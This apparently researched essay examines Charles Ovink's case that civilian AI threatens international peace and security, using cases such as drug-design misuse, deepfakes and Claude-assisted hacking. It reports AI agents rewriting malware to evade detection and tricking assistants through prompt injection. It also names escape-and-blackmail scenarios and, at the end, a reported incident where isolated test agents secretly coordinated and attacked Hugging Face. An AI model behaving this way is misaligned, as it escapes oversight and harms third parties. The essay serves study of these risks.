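# Charles Ovink on the risks that civilian AI poses to international peace and security

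## Charles Ovink's argument and where it comes from

Charles Ovink is a political affairs officer at the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), which supports governments' work on disarmament and arms control. He argues that artificial intelligence built for peaceful purposes can endanger international peace and security, and that the people who build it share the duty to prevent this. He focuses on civilian AI, meaning AI that companies, universities or individuals research, develop or deploy for non-military purposes. Examples include drug discovery software, chatbots and the tracking features of camera drones.

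Civilian AI is a slightly unusual subject for someone in Ovink's office. In the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), he told members of the House of Lords that UNODA concentrates on the military use of AI. The office also supports the intergovernmental talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention.

Ovink's background is in international politics. According to UNODA's *Promoting Responsible Innovation in Artificial Intelligence for Peace and Security*, he worked at the UN's regional disarmament centre for Asia and the Pacific and at the United Nations University, and has a master's degree from Waseda University in Tokyo, focused on political security and power transition. He wrote his longer works on AI with Vincent Boulanin and Jules Palayer, researchers at the Stockholm International Peace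 Research Institute (SIPRI), where Boulanin directs the programme on AI governance.

### The project with SIPRI

Ovink's argument predates the UNODA and SIPRI project that made it known. Boulanin and colleagues published a SIPRI study of responsible AI research and international peace in November 2020, and Ovink sat on a panel at the Stockholm Security Conference that year. UNODA's *Responsible AI and peace and security* lists both. In August 2022 Ovink and Boulanin presented the argument to engineers in *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. Three months later the Council of the European Union decided to fund a three-year initiative on the same theme. UNODA and SIPRI launched it in early 2023, and Ovink leads UNODA's part of the work, according to SIPRI's author page *Charles Ovink*.

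The project set out to get the civilian AI community more involved in reducing the risks of misuse. Misuse here means deliberately using a technology in a way its creators did not intend and would find undesirable or harmful. In *Responsible Innovation in Artificial Intelligence for Peace and Security*, the closing post of the project's blog, Ovink describes how UNODA and SIPRI helped educators develop teaching materials, trained students directly, and brought companies and professional associations together with governments and academics.

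He also reports that over three years the two organisations held seven dialogues on particular AI risks and forms of governance, two public panels, six closed roundtables with companies, five workshops for graduate students, four roundtables with professors and three briefings. They produced ten podcast episodes, ten blog posts, a handbook and a policy report. UNODA's *Supporting AI practitioners in addressing critical risks* (2025) appears alongside accounts of two small workshops, one in Tallinn in February 2024 with 18 participants from 13 countries, and one in Lisbon that June with 18 from 11. For 2024 as a whole, Ovink counts AI doctoral students from 54 states. These figures measure activity and don't show whether any participant later changed a design or held back a release, which is the kind of result Ovink ultimately calls for.

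### Texts and talks

Most of Ovink's argument appears in five texts. His solo essay appeared in the Observer Research Foundation's series on facts and fears about AI. The foundation (ORF) is an Indian think tank. The longest text is SIPRI's policy report, *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*.

| Date | Text | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Article in *IEEE Spectrum*, later the first post on the UNODA blog that Ovink closed | Ovink and Boulanin |
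| Undated, probably 2023 | Essay for ORF | Ovink |
| July 2025 | *Handbook on Responsible Innovation in AI for International Peace and Security* | Ovink, Boulanin and Palayer |
| November 2025 | Policy report for SIPRI | Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink |
| Undated, probably November 2025 or later | Tenth and last post on the UNODA blog, by Ovink | Ovink |

In the undated ORF essay, Ovink discusses a May 2023 statement on extinction risk and calls the UNODA–SIPRI project new, so he most likely wrote the essay in the middle or second half of 2023. In the closing post, also undated, he treats the SIPRI report as available, so he wrote the post no earlier than about November 2025.

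Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink state in the SIPRI report that its findings are their own and not the institutional views of SIPRI, UNODA or the EU. The ORF essay likewise gives Ovink's personal views. When he gave evidence to the Lords, however, he told the committee that he represented his office.

That evidence, from 30 March 2023, is also the fullest verbatim record of Ovink speaking. Most of the session concerned autonomous weapons, but he repeatedly brought up civilian technology. When a member asked each witness for a single recommendation to the British government, Ovink said the government should support building peace and security concerns into the ordinary risk management of AI developers, civilian as well as military. He cited PRINCE2, a project management method he understood to have come from the British government, as an example of a practice that had spread internationally without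 a treaty.

The written record of his other appearances is thinner. In the first episode of the project's podcast, he and Boulanin introduced the key concepts and the ways people can misuse civilian AI; UNODA provides show notes with the recording. On 18 October 2024 he moderated a side event at the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's committee on disarmament, before more than 60 people. UNODA's summary reports the panellists' answers and the three questions he asked them: how civilian AI affects peace and security, what current governance does about it, and how to connect the separate governance structures. In July 2025 he, Palayer and Vivianne Manlai of the Talos Network spoke to more than 200 people at the AI for Good summit in Geneva, where they said that change had to start with educating AI practitioners.

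He later addressed roboticists at the Conference on Robot Learning in Seoul. UNODA's *Doing Innovation Responsibly* (2025) describes the session, which Google DeepMind and Seoul National University hosted on 27 September 2025 and where he joined a panel on large models for robots. On 13 October 2025 he met researchers at Princeton University's programme on Science and Global Security. UNODA's published summaries of these talks are good evidence of his audiences and themes, but not of his exact claims. The Princeton talk is the latest one with a date. If he has said anything new on the subject in 2026, it is most likely in the undated closing post.

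### What the terms cover

"International peace and security" is a phrase from the UN Charter, which makes maintaining it the UN's first purpose. Ovink and his co-authors use the phrase broadly to cover armed conflict and terrorism, as well as cyberattacks and political disinformation, reasoning that such acts can destabilise states or worsen relations between them.

"Dual-use" has two meanings. In the SIPRI report, Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink trace the term to the US Office of Technology Assessment, which used it in the 1990s for technologies that underlie weapons of mass destruction but also serve peaceful purposes. People in arms control and export control (the licensing of sensitive goods, software and knowledge for transfer abroad) still use this narrow sense, in which a technology is dual-use if it has both civilian and military uses. In the broad sense, a technology is dual-use if it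 has a good, or at least harmless, intended use and a harmful one that its developers did not intend.

If someone uses a voice generator to fake a politician's confession just before an election, the narrow sense is of little use because no army is involved. The broad sense covers the case, and Ovink's argument needs it because a good part of what worries him is political or criminal rather than military. But the broad sense also covers everyday objects such as kitchen knives. Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink accept that many technologies, "from machetes to cars", lend themselves to violence. They reply that AI stands out because it makes sophisticated harm easier and larger in scale, and sometimes makes new kinds of harm possible.

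Civilian AI is hard to separate from military AI. Ovink told the Lords committee that a state's neighbours may see a "scrupulously civilian" AI capacity as a latent military one. On that view, a purely civilian programme can affect relations between states before anyone has misused it.

### The argument in steps

In his closing post Ovink numbers his own premises, with the second and third below as a single point. Laid out in full, the argument runs:

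1. AI is a dual-use technology with large effects, and people can misuse civilian AI in ways that harm international peace and security.
2. Neither states nor any other group can deal with that misuse alone.
3. Governments handle civilian and military AI in separate processes, and the misuse of civilian AI falls between them.
4. People who work on civilian AI are often unaware of the risk.
5. Therefore, efforts to reduce the risk have to engage those people.

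His standard example for the first premise is an experiment that became public in 2022. Researchers took a machine-learning model that predicted whether drug candidates were toxic and adapted it to design toxic molecules instead. It suggested 40,000 in six hours. The researchers meant this as a warning and withheld the specifics, so the experiment is evidence of how easily a medical tool can be adapted to design weapons, not a case of actual misuse.

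The second premise has two halves, the first of which concerns states. Ovink and Boulanin wrote in 2022 that officials may lack the expertise to spot worrying developments, and that regulation is highly politicised and may not keep pace with the technology. They added that the available tools, such as strict export controls, could damage the openness that AI research depends on. In the ORF essay, Ovink adds that algorithms and data are hard to control because they are intangible and change quickly. He also notes that companies guard their proprietary code, and that the people and resources needed to repurpose AI exist all over the world. He put the point most strongly when the Lords asked him about the open letter calling for a pause in AI development. He answered that even complete agreement among all states would have little effect unless the process also involved the private sector, civil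 society and academia.

The later work gives more weight to the other half of the argument, that industry cannot manage the risks alone either. In 2022 Ovink and Boulanin presented voluntary measures partly as a way to avoid government restrictions, though they also called government processes "absolutely necessary". By 2025 Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink called risk management a collective action problem, in which each company has reason to hold back unless the others act too, and they concluded in the SIPRI report that self-governance would not be enough.

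The evidence for the fourth premise, an empirical claim, is mixed. UNODA bases it on earlier work by UNODA and SIPRI, and the project took the premise as its starting point, so the project's existence does not confirm it. The 2022 article instead cites more than 150 "responsible AI" initiatives, the vast majority of which dealt with matters such as health care, employment and criminal justice and ignored international security. This shows that the guidance neglects the subject, and one can plausibly infer that practitioners are unaware of it. The consultations for the SIPRI report give more direct evidence. Small and medium-sized companies commonly said that they seldom treated dual-use concerns as a high priority and that they thought large firms were much better prepared to handle them.

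The authors themselves say that the large companies with the most advanced models routinely take measures against political, criminal and violent misuse. So the premise looks sound for small firms and university laboratories, but much weaker for these few companies.

Lack of awareness may also be the wrong diagnosis. Ovink and Boulanin themselves mention practitioners who regard security as the business of states, or who keep quiet for fear of harming their reputation or giving someone harmful ideas. Ovink told the Lords committee that modern development often splits work among engineers in ways that make it hard for them to follow the distant consequences of their decisions. A course on dual-use risk would help someone who has never thought about the problem, but it would do much less for an engineer who knows the risk and sees only one component of the product, or whose employer would rather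 not discuss it.

The fifth step follows only if practitioners can also do something useful once they are engaged. Ovink and Boulanin make this claim in the 2022 article, where they call AI researchers a potential "first line of defence" and say they are among the best placed to judge how others might misuse their work. The conclusion depends on this claim, which is easier to accept for a researcher who decides what to publish than for one who has no say over what happens to a finished system.

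### The gap between civilian and military governance

The third premise is the one Ovink, as a UN official, is best placed to observe. In his closing post he gives two examples each of civilian and military governance. The Global Digital Compact, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 2024, and the EU's AI Act both exclude military applications. The talks on lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular types of arms, and the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) cover only military applications. None of the four clearly covers a civilian product that somebody turns to hostile use. Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink report that diplomats negotiating the Compact largely left out the question of how civilian advances could become weapons, because military AI was beyond their mandate.

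*The Role of "Everyone Else" in the International Effort Toward Responsible AI*, from Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's global policy institute, also describes most international discussion of AI governance as leaving out military uses, either explicitly or by avoiding words such as "defense" and "weapons".

The examples show that there are two tracks, but it is less clear that everything between them is ungoverned. A law can exclude armies and still bind the maker of a civilian system that criminals later misuse. According to UNODA's summary of the October 2024 panel that Ovink moderated, Boulanin himself cited the EU's AI Act as a significant regulatory advance. The gap is best understood as a shortage of places where experts in civilian AI and experts in international security consider the same case together, more than as a complete absence of rules.

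Events in 2026 have narrowed this gap somewhat. Much of the new activity comes from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), a research body in Geneva, and a good part of it still separates military AI from civilian AI. UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* (2026), published in January, addresses companies directly, as Ovink would wish, but its guidelines are voluntary and cover only military AI. In June the institute opened a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security, whose name at least leaves room for civilian technology. UNIDIR (2026) describes it as a permanent platform for AI governance in that field. *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News in October, reports that all five major nuclear powers have contributed money. Yet the international forum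 that the centre was about to launch that week was again for military uses, and the institute's director, Robin Geiss, was vague about what it would do.

Two developments do connect the civilian and military tracks. Geiss also announced a research initiative on the misuse of AI by armed groups, which he said were already using the technology to plan and carry out operations. Such groups mostly use what is available on the civilian market, and Ovink had told the Lords committee in 2023 that diversion and misuse of civilian technology were the main concern with non-state actors. On the civilian side, the UN's new scientific panel on AI warned in June 2026 that the technology could do catastrophic harm "either on its own or due to malicious users", according to *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, a timeline from the UN's regional information centre, UNRIC. Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink had named that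 panel among the intended readers of their report. Both developments bring the subject into the two tracks, but neither obliges a state or a company to act, so Ovink's third premise still holds in late 2026, though in a weaker form than when he wrote it.

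## How civilian AI can come to threaten peace and security

In the SIPRI report, Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink distinguish three ways civilian AI can lead to harm. In misuse, someone intends the harm. Accidental risk is the risk that using an AI system as intended has unintended harmful effects. Structural risk is the risk that AI's development and spread change economies, societies or relations between states in harmful ways.

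Ovink writes mostly about misuse. Typically, someone builds a tool for a peaceful purpose, and someone else obtains it, adapts it at little cost, and uses it for political, criminal or military ends.

### The drug-discovery study

The 2022 experiment that Ovink likes to cite came from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a North Carolina firm that looks for drugs against rare and communicable diseases. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, it began with an invitation to speak at a Swiss conference about how people might misuse drug-design software. Sean Ekins, the chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, decided to try misusing their own program. A computer from 2015 was enough to run the program, which listed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons and many new ones. Urbina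 said the run was no different from the firm's usual work.

The new molecules are only predicted to be toxic. Ekins and Urbina were uneasy about what they had done, and they neither narrowed down the list nor tested anything on it. As the review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out, the study therefore did not show that the new molecules are poisonous. The list also included known weapons, which suggests that the search could find real poisons. But someone would still have to make and deliver a proposed molecule to use it as a weapon. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly shown that what looks possible in theory may fail in practice.

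The study is also poor evidence of what amateurs could do. Ekins and Urbina were specialists using their own software, so they didn't have to obtain the tool, and they stopped well before using the results. They demonstrated only the adaptation step, which took very little effort for people with their skills.

In his ORF essay, Ovink also uses the episode to argue that life scientists recognise this kind of risk partly because they have long worked with arms control experts. He thinks AI practitioners have no comparable relationship. The study's origin fits his point, since a weapons conference prompted a drug company to ask the question.

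### Misuse in politics, crime and war

The SIPRI report gives one actual case of misuse for each of three domains: political, cyber and physical.

The political case comes from Slovakia, where an AI-generated audio clip appeared online two days before the 2023 parliamentary election. In it, Michal Šimečka, the main pro-European candidate, seemed to discuss electoral fraud with a prominent journalist. Both denied it, but the country had entered a pre-election period in which the media may not discuss the campaign. Šimečka had led in the polls but lost to Robert Fico, who had promised to end military support for Ukraine. If the clip decided the election, it also affected the war in neighbouring Ukraine.

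Whether it did is disputed. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, call that explanation reductive. Fico's supporters were less willing to talk to pollsters, so the polls probably understated his support. Pro-Kremlin websites had been active in Slovakia since at least 2010, and only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government before the vote. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation*, by contrast, credits the clip with a key role in mobilising disenchanted voters, but describes its own analysis as speculative because it lacked data. No one has firmly established that Russia helped to produce the clip. The case shows that someone tried to influence an election with a convincing fake, but not whether the attempt worked.

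The cyber case comes from the American company Anthropic, which reported in August 2025 that criminals had used its AI model, Claude, to steal personal data on a large scale and extort the victims. Claude helped them choose which data to steal, set the ransoms and write the threatening notes. Extortion for profit is ordinary crime and, by itself, a weak example of a threat to international peace, but Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink include it because such an operation would once have required more people and more technical skill. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) also covers a more clearly international case, in which North Korean IT workers used AI to get jobs by fraud.

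Ovink and his co-authors cite camera drones as an example from the physical domain, because their AI features let them navigate by themselves and follow people or objects. DJI, the largest maker of commercial drones, publicly opposes any use of its products as weapons, but fighters in Ukraine have used them on a massive scale. Nobody seriously disputes this case, but it is weaker evidence about AI in particular, since a cheap flying camera is useful to an army with or without software that tracks people.

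A case from 2026 links civilian AI to a war. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking espionage group, probably linked to the Russian state, that used Claude against more than 20 organisations. Most were in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies and defence companies. The group used AI to run deceptive email campaigns, carry out parts of the break-ins and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen material. When a security product detected the group's malicious software, AI agents rewrote the software until the product no longer detected it. The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system.

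The main source for Claude's part in this is the company that sells Claude, which has an interest in showing that it catches such users. Some outside support comes from Microsoft, which had published an account in July 2026 of one technique the group used, involving hotel guest Wi-Fi.

Unlike the drug-discovery study, most of these cases depended little on adapting the AI. The Slovak clip needed only a voice generator that worked as designed. The spies built elaborate workflows around Claude, but they used it for the kind of programming and sorting that honest customers also want. This makes misuse hard to recognise. In another case in the same report, a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find middlemen in China and Hong Kong and to draft enquiries that hid the final buyer. Anthropic notes that each request looked mundane on its own.

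### How AI differs from cars and machetes

The SIPRI report mentions that Toyota pick-up trucks became the favourite vehicles of the terrorist organisation ISIS, but nobody concluded that car designers needed training in international security. The report argues for treating AI differently because misusing it can take less skill, happen on a larger scale and cause new kinds of harm.

The evidence for the first two is good. Almost anyone with enough time can now make a clip like the Slovak one, and an attacker can sometimes use plain-language instructions to trick an AI assistant into leaking private information. Anthropic reports that a politically motivated hacker, various individual criminals and a state spy each sustained campaigns against many victims that would have taken many skilled operators a year earlier.

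The claim about new kinds of harm is much weaker. The only evidence given for it is the drug-discovery study, and even a new nerve agent would belong to a very old class of weapon.

Lower skill and larger scale are also differences of degree, since a pick-up truck gives a militia mobility it could not have built itself. A better answer to the objection is that software is much harder to track than a truck. The three reasons Ovink gives in his ORF essay for why AI is hard to control are most relevant here.

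Ovink argues first that algorithms and data are intangible and change fast. Customs officers can stop a truck at the border, but AI developers routinely pass models, data and know-how to colleagues, publishers and customers over the internet. Kolja Brockmann, who writes on the UNODA blog about export controls, points out that each transfer is an opportunity for diversion, in which a technology reaches an unintended recipient or is used for an unintended purpose. Because the technology changes fast, a list of controlled models can be out of date soon after officials agree on it.

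Ovink's second reason is that companies guard their proprietary code and data. The effects of this secrecy are more mixed. It makes it hard for governments and outside researchers to examine a system, but it also lets a company control access. Anthropic was able to detect the Russian group and cut it off because the group depended on the company's service. But people can get around such controls. The Moscow procurement manager evaded Anthropic's geographic restrictions with a VPN, a service that disguises a user's location. After Anthropic banned a platform that was covertly giving researchers in unsupported countries access to Claude, the operator was back within days.

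The third reason is that the people and materials needed to repurpose AI are available all over the world. Righetti and Boulanin, also writing on the UNODA blog, attribute Ukraine's improvised drones, for example, to affordable commercial drones, spare parts, 3D printers and open-source software, which let people with little money or technical background build and control military robots. They think misuse of open robotics research is more likely to cause harm than misuse of nuclear or biological research, which requires far more resources.

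Ovink's three reasons don't all apply to the same systems. Corporate secrecy makes closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, harder to oversee. Free copying is the main problem with models that their developers have published.

### Open release and restriction

In arms control, proliferation is the spread of weapons, or the means of making them, to more states and groups. With AI, this can happen through ordinary diffusion, as people publish, release, sell or copy models, code, data and know-how. The clearest case is an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Its developer can't recall the copies and may not know who is using them.

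Samuel Segun, a researcher at the Global Centre on AI Governance, argues on the UNODA blog that releasing AI models openly could help terrorists, criminals and hostile states. His evidence includes a 2023 guide by supporters of Islamic State on using generative AI, and a collection of more than 5,000 AI-generated items from terrorist and violent extremist groups. He acknowledges that the groups may not have made these items with open models. The collection is therefore evidence that extremists use AI, but provides little evidence of how much open release helps them.

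How much it could help depends partly on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Estimates from 2026 range from about three to seven months:

| Source | What it compares | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* | Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, on 3 December | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon's Ergo on the same date | 177 days |
| Mozilla report, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* | Chinese open-weight models and leading American ones | 4 months |
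| Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* | Cybersecurity ability, October | 6–7 months |

The cybersecurity figure comes from the research group Epoch AI and concerns GLM-5.3, a model by the developer Z.ai. The estimates compare test scores, which are an imperfect guide to what an attacker could do. But Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 also used security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. If the estimates are about right, a company that keeps a model with strong hacking abilities behind safeguards gains around half a year before anyone can download something similar, which is long enough to repair a good deal of software but probably not to negotiate an international rule.

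The SIPRI report also describes a concern that open release would narrow the gap between states, including in military AI, and make it easier to weaponise commercial drones. But restricting access may lead states that feel inferior to respond with trade measures or develop destabilising weapons. The report cites the American export controls on AI chips for China as an example. China's responses included a resolution at the UN General Assembly criticising multilateral export controls.

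Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink consider both concerns plausible and conclude that the spread of AI will have geopolitical effects however it happens. This seems right but doesn't much help someone decide whether to release a particular model. The example is also fairly mild, since a critical resolution is diplomatic friction, far from armed conflict. Openness can also be part of the rivalry. Williams (2026) warns in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that the American strategy of leading through the most advanced models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

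### Harm without misuse

The accidental pathway includes systems that fail and systems that work as intended but have harmful side effects. Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink also discuss the disputed possibility that humans could lose control of very capable AI under this pathway, but their more immediate example is pollution of the information ecosystem, the whole supply of information that people rely on.

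Civilian AI can threaten peace and security through the accumulation of errors, without anyone intending harm. As chatbots' factual errors pile up online, citizens and officials find it harder to tell what is true, and trust in government information falls. If a large cyberattack then paralyses part of the economy, the government may struggle to calm a public that has already decided which foreign state is to blame and wants retaliation.

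Each link is plausible, but the SIPRI report gives no case in which the whole chain has occurred. Slovakia also suggests that the causation can run the other way. According to De Nadal and Jančárik, existing distrust made the country receptive to a fake. They cite studies finding that fake news has not flooded the internet, but doubt that those results apply to countries with very low trust in the media.

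The structural pathway may involve no error or faulty product. Suppose that a few countries use advanced AI to automate much of their research and development. Their science and industry would pull ahead, and they would probably use the same abilities to modernise their armed forces. Other states might then arm themselves or look for another way to compensate. Ovink told the Lords committee that neighbours may see a civilian AI capacity as a latent military one. That perception could start this process before a leading country has built any new weapons.

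This pathway is the hardest to connect to any one person's work. An engineer can ask how a criminal might abuse a product, but no single product shifts the balance of power, and the engineer's own government may regard that shift as the goal.

### The limits of "misuse"

Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink define misuse by the creators' intentions, which has some odd results. DJI opposes all combat use of its drones, so Ukrainian soldiers who use them to defend their country count as misusing them. If DJI had welcomed military customers, the same flights would not be misuse.

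In 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude was reportedly running in Maven, a system made by the software company Palantir, when American forces used Maven to help strike targets in Iran (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). Anthropic had sought assurances from the US government that Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, which implies that it accepted at least some other uses. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. An appeals court upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026).

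The SIPRI definition gives a private company's preferences a great deal of weight in deciding what counts as a security problem. Using Claude to help select targets is not misuse if Anthropic agreed to it, however much harm results, while putting Claude into an autonomous weapon against the company's wishes would be misuse even if American law allowed it. The definition also assumes that the company knows what its product is doing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision, but he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in a strike that killed about 120 children at a school.

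Brockmann offers the start of an alternative. He notes that the AI field has no shared definition of misuse and that people don't generally regard military uses as misuse "per se". Definitions commonly include use for weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, and violations of human rights or of international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. He adds that certain military uses of a system supplied for civilian purposes may also count as misuse, or at least call for extra thought by the supplier.

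A test based on purpose and law would fit Ovink's concern with peace and security better than one based on the creator's wishes. It would allow lawful self-defence with a hobby drone and rule out an unlawful attack even if the supplier had approved the sale. It would be harder for AI practitioners to apply, though, because they know what they meant to build but can rarely judge whether an attack was lawful. It would also leave out lawful military uses that frighten a neighbouring state into arming itself, which only the structural pathway covers.

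## Which risks are established and which should come first

Ovink thinks public debate puts the wrong AI risks first. In his ORF essay he complains that the press worries about "Terminator"-like machines and vaguely defined existential risks, while existing AI threatens international peace and security and people already have the means to respond. He blames this partly on industry. Private companies lead AI development, so the risks they talk about and the definitions they use shape the debate, even among arms control specialists.

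His main examples are two open letters from 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute called for a pause on "giant AI experiments", saying that AI systems were becoming competitive with humans at general tasks (a claim Ovink calls contested). In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Ovink reads both as mainly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a single system that can turn to any kind of task as a human can, and therefore about hypothetical risks. He says that AGI does not exist yet and has no agreed definition, and that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had expected it by 1978.

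This reading fits the March letter better than the May statement, which doesn't mention AGI or explain how AI would cause extinction. Someone could sign the May statement because they fear that terrorists will use AI to start a pandemic, which is a case of misuse. Ovink is also rather quick to treat hypothetical risks as less urgent. A nuclear war between states is hypothetical too, and preventing one is a large part of disarmament officials' work.

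### Known and speculative risks

Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink are more cautious in the 2025 SIPRI report. They write that until very recently experts didn't consider it realistic that AI could escape human control, but that recent advances "changed the equation". They cite the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who finds the scenario increasingly plausible, and describe what worries some researchers, such as an AI that seizes critical infrastructure and blackmails people into leaving it switched on. They still call the scenario highly contested. They also repeat the complaint that it distracts from urgent problems, but now attribute it to "many actors" in the AI community.

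The three authors separate known risks from speculative ones. Misuse mostly counts as known, so experts debate how severe it will be, not whether it will happen. They debate both how likely and how severe accidental and structural risks are, because those scenarios depend on assumptions about how fast AI will improve and spread. Sceptics such as Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, expected progress to slow for lack of training data, computing power or better methods. That slowdown had not happened by late 2026.

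Experts also tend to prioritise the risks closest to their own work. According to the report, worries about loss of control come mostly from AI experts in the Global North, while experts who come from or study the Global South often put present inequality and ecological damage first. Philanthropic funding may reinforce this pattern, since by some accounts funders spent $110–130 million in 2024 on speculative existential risks from advanced AI.

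Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink don't think governments need to wait for experts to agree. They point out that every major technology of the twentieth century divided experts, and that the people they consulted all wanted AI developed responsibly. They also cite Anca Dragan, who directs AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind and holds that people can and should address known and speculative risks in parallel. They think the same responsible innovation practices help with both.

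This is a good reason to start work, but it doesn't help much in deciding what to do first. A small company that can afford only one kind of test still has to choose which one. Ovink does show a preference in the closing post of the UNODA blog, where he lists structural and accidental risks and then, "most critically", misuse.

### The expert poll

The report's only numbers on how experts rank these dangers come from a small poll. The authors invited internationally recognised experts from government, academia, civil society and industry to a series of dialogues, and asked them to rate their concern about the misuse of AI in each domain from 0 to 5. The experts then chose whether generative AI mainly expanded existing threats in each domain, changed their typical character, or was game-changing because it introduced new threats.

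| Domain | Rated their concern 5 | Average rating | Called generative AI game-changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 14 of 15 | 4.9 | 8 of 15 |
| Cyber or digital | 9 of 15 | 4.4 | 9 of 14 |
| Physical | 1 of 14 | 3.7 | 3 of 11 |

Within this group, the difference between political misuse and physical attacks is too large to dismiss. The digital domain's lead over the political one on the second question is only one person, so it can be dismissed. The ratings are high throughout, with only one of the 44 below 3. Nine of the 14 experts gave physical attacks a 4, so the low position of physical attacks in the table doesn't mean that the experts thought them unimportant.

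The poll can't show what AI experts in general believe. The authors chose whom to invite, and people who agree to discuss misuse with UNODA and SIPRI probably worry about it more than most. "Concern" also mixes likelihood with severity. An expert might give political deception a 5 because it happens constantly, while thinking a single successful physical attack would be far worse. Most importantly for Ovink's ordering, the questions covered only misuse, so even a much larger poll of this design couldn't show that misuse should come before loss of control.

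### Biological weapons

Biological weapons are the hardest risk to assess in the physical domain. According to the SIPRI report, AI researchers typically worry that AI makes the necessary knowledge easier to get, while biosecurity experts are more likely to stress an attacker's intent, skill and money. The biosecurity experts point out that these weapons were difficult and expensive for past state programmes to produce.

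Palayer made the cautious case on the UNODA blog, drawing on a dialogue the project held in December 2023. In early exercises at the research institute RAND and at MIT, people with little scientific training used chatbots to help plan a biological attack. Palayer thought the exercises mostly showed the chatbots' limits. The chatbots offered some help but also made things up and lacked practical know-how that no one had put online. He concluded, reasonably for the chatbots of 2023, that AI did not by itself fundamentally raise the likelihood of biological attacks, though developers should still take precautions.

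Later studies give a more mixed picture. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets that allowed the comparison. The models often did better alone than the novices did using them, so the novices were not getting all the help available.

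In a real laboratory, however, AI help did not improve novices' performance. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports this result from the largest public randomised trial of such help in this field. The result seems to support the biosecurity experts, since knowing what to do is different from being able to do it.

But the novices' lack of practical skill was only part of the reason. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the trial's transcripts and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 give more accurate advice, so the trial's reassuring result may already be out of date. Only another trial could show whether better advice leads to better laboratory work.

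Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and argue that the simplest route to biological harm needs only basic laboratory skills. They and their co-authors are scientists at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, with about 60 years of laboratory experience between them. Their article shows that some biosecurity experts are alarmed, as well as AI researchers. Opinion remains divided, though, and *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, reports that a good number of scientists consider current safeguards sufficient.

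The focus on novices may also miss the more likely users. People with laboratory training don't face the obstacle that held the novices back. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases that Anthropic published in September, in which scientists used Claude for worrying biological research. But research that could contribute to a weapon doesn't prove that anyone wanted to make one. Anthropic blocked the chats voluntarily, and Gounder points out that no law sets such limits.

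Ovink can fairly call some misuse of AI an established risk, such as AI-assisted hacking or fake recordings, but the risk of a man-made epidemic is less certain. The evidence on AI-assisted biological weapons consists of trials, test scores and suspicious requests, and the most worrying scenarios still depend on predictions about future models and users.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an accidental risk became much less speculative. OpenAI was testing AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation. METR, an AI evaluation organisation, investigated with Redwood Research, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board. About 700 of them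 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. No malicious user directed them, and OpenAI did not know that the attack was under way, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

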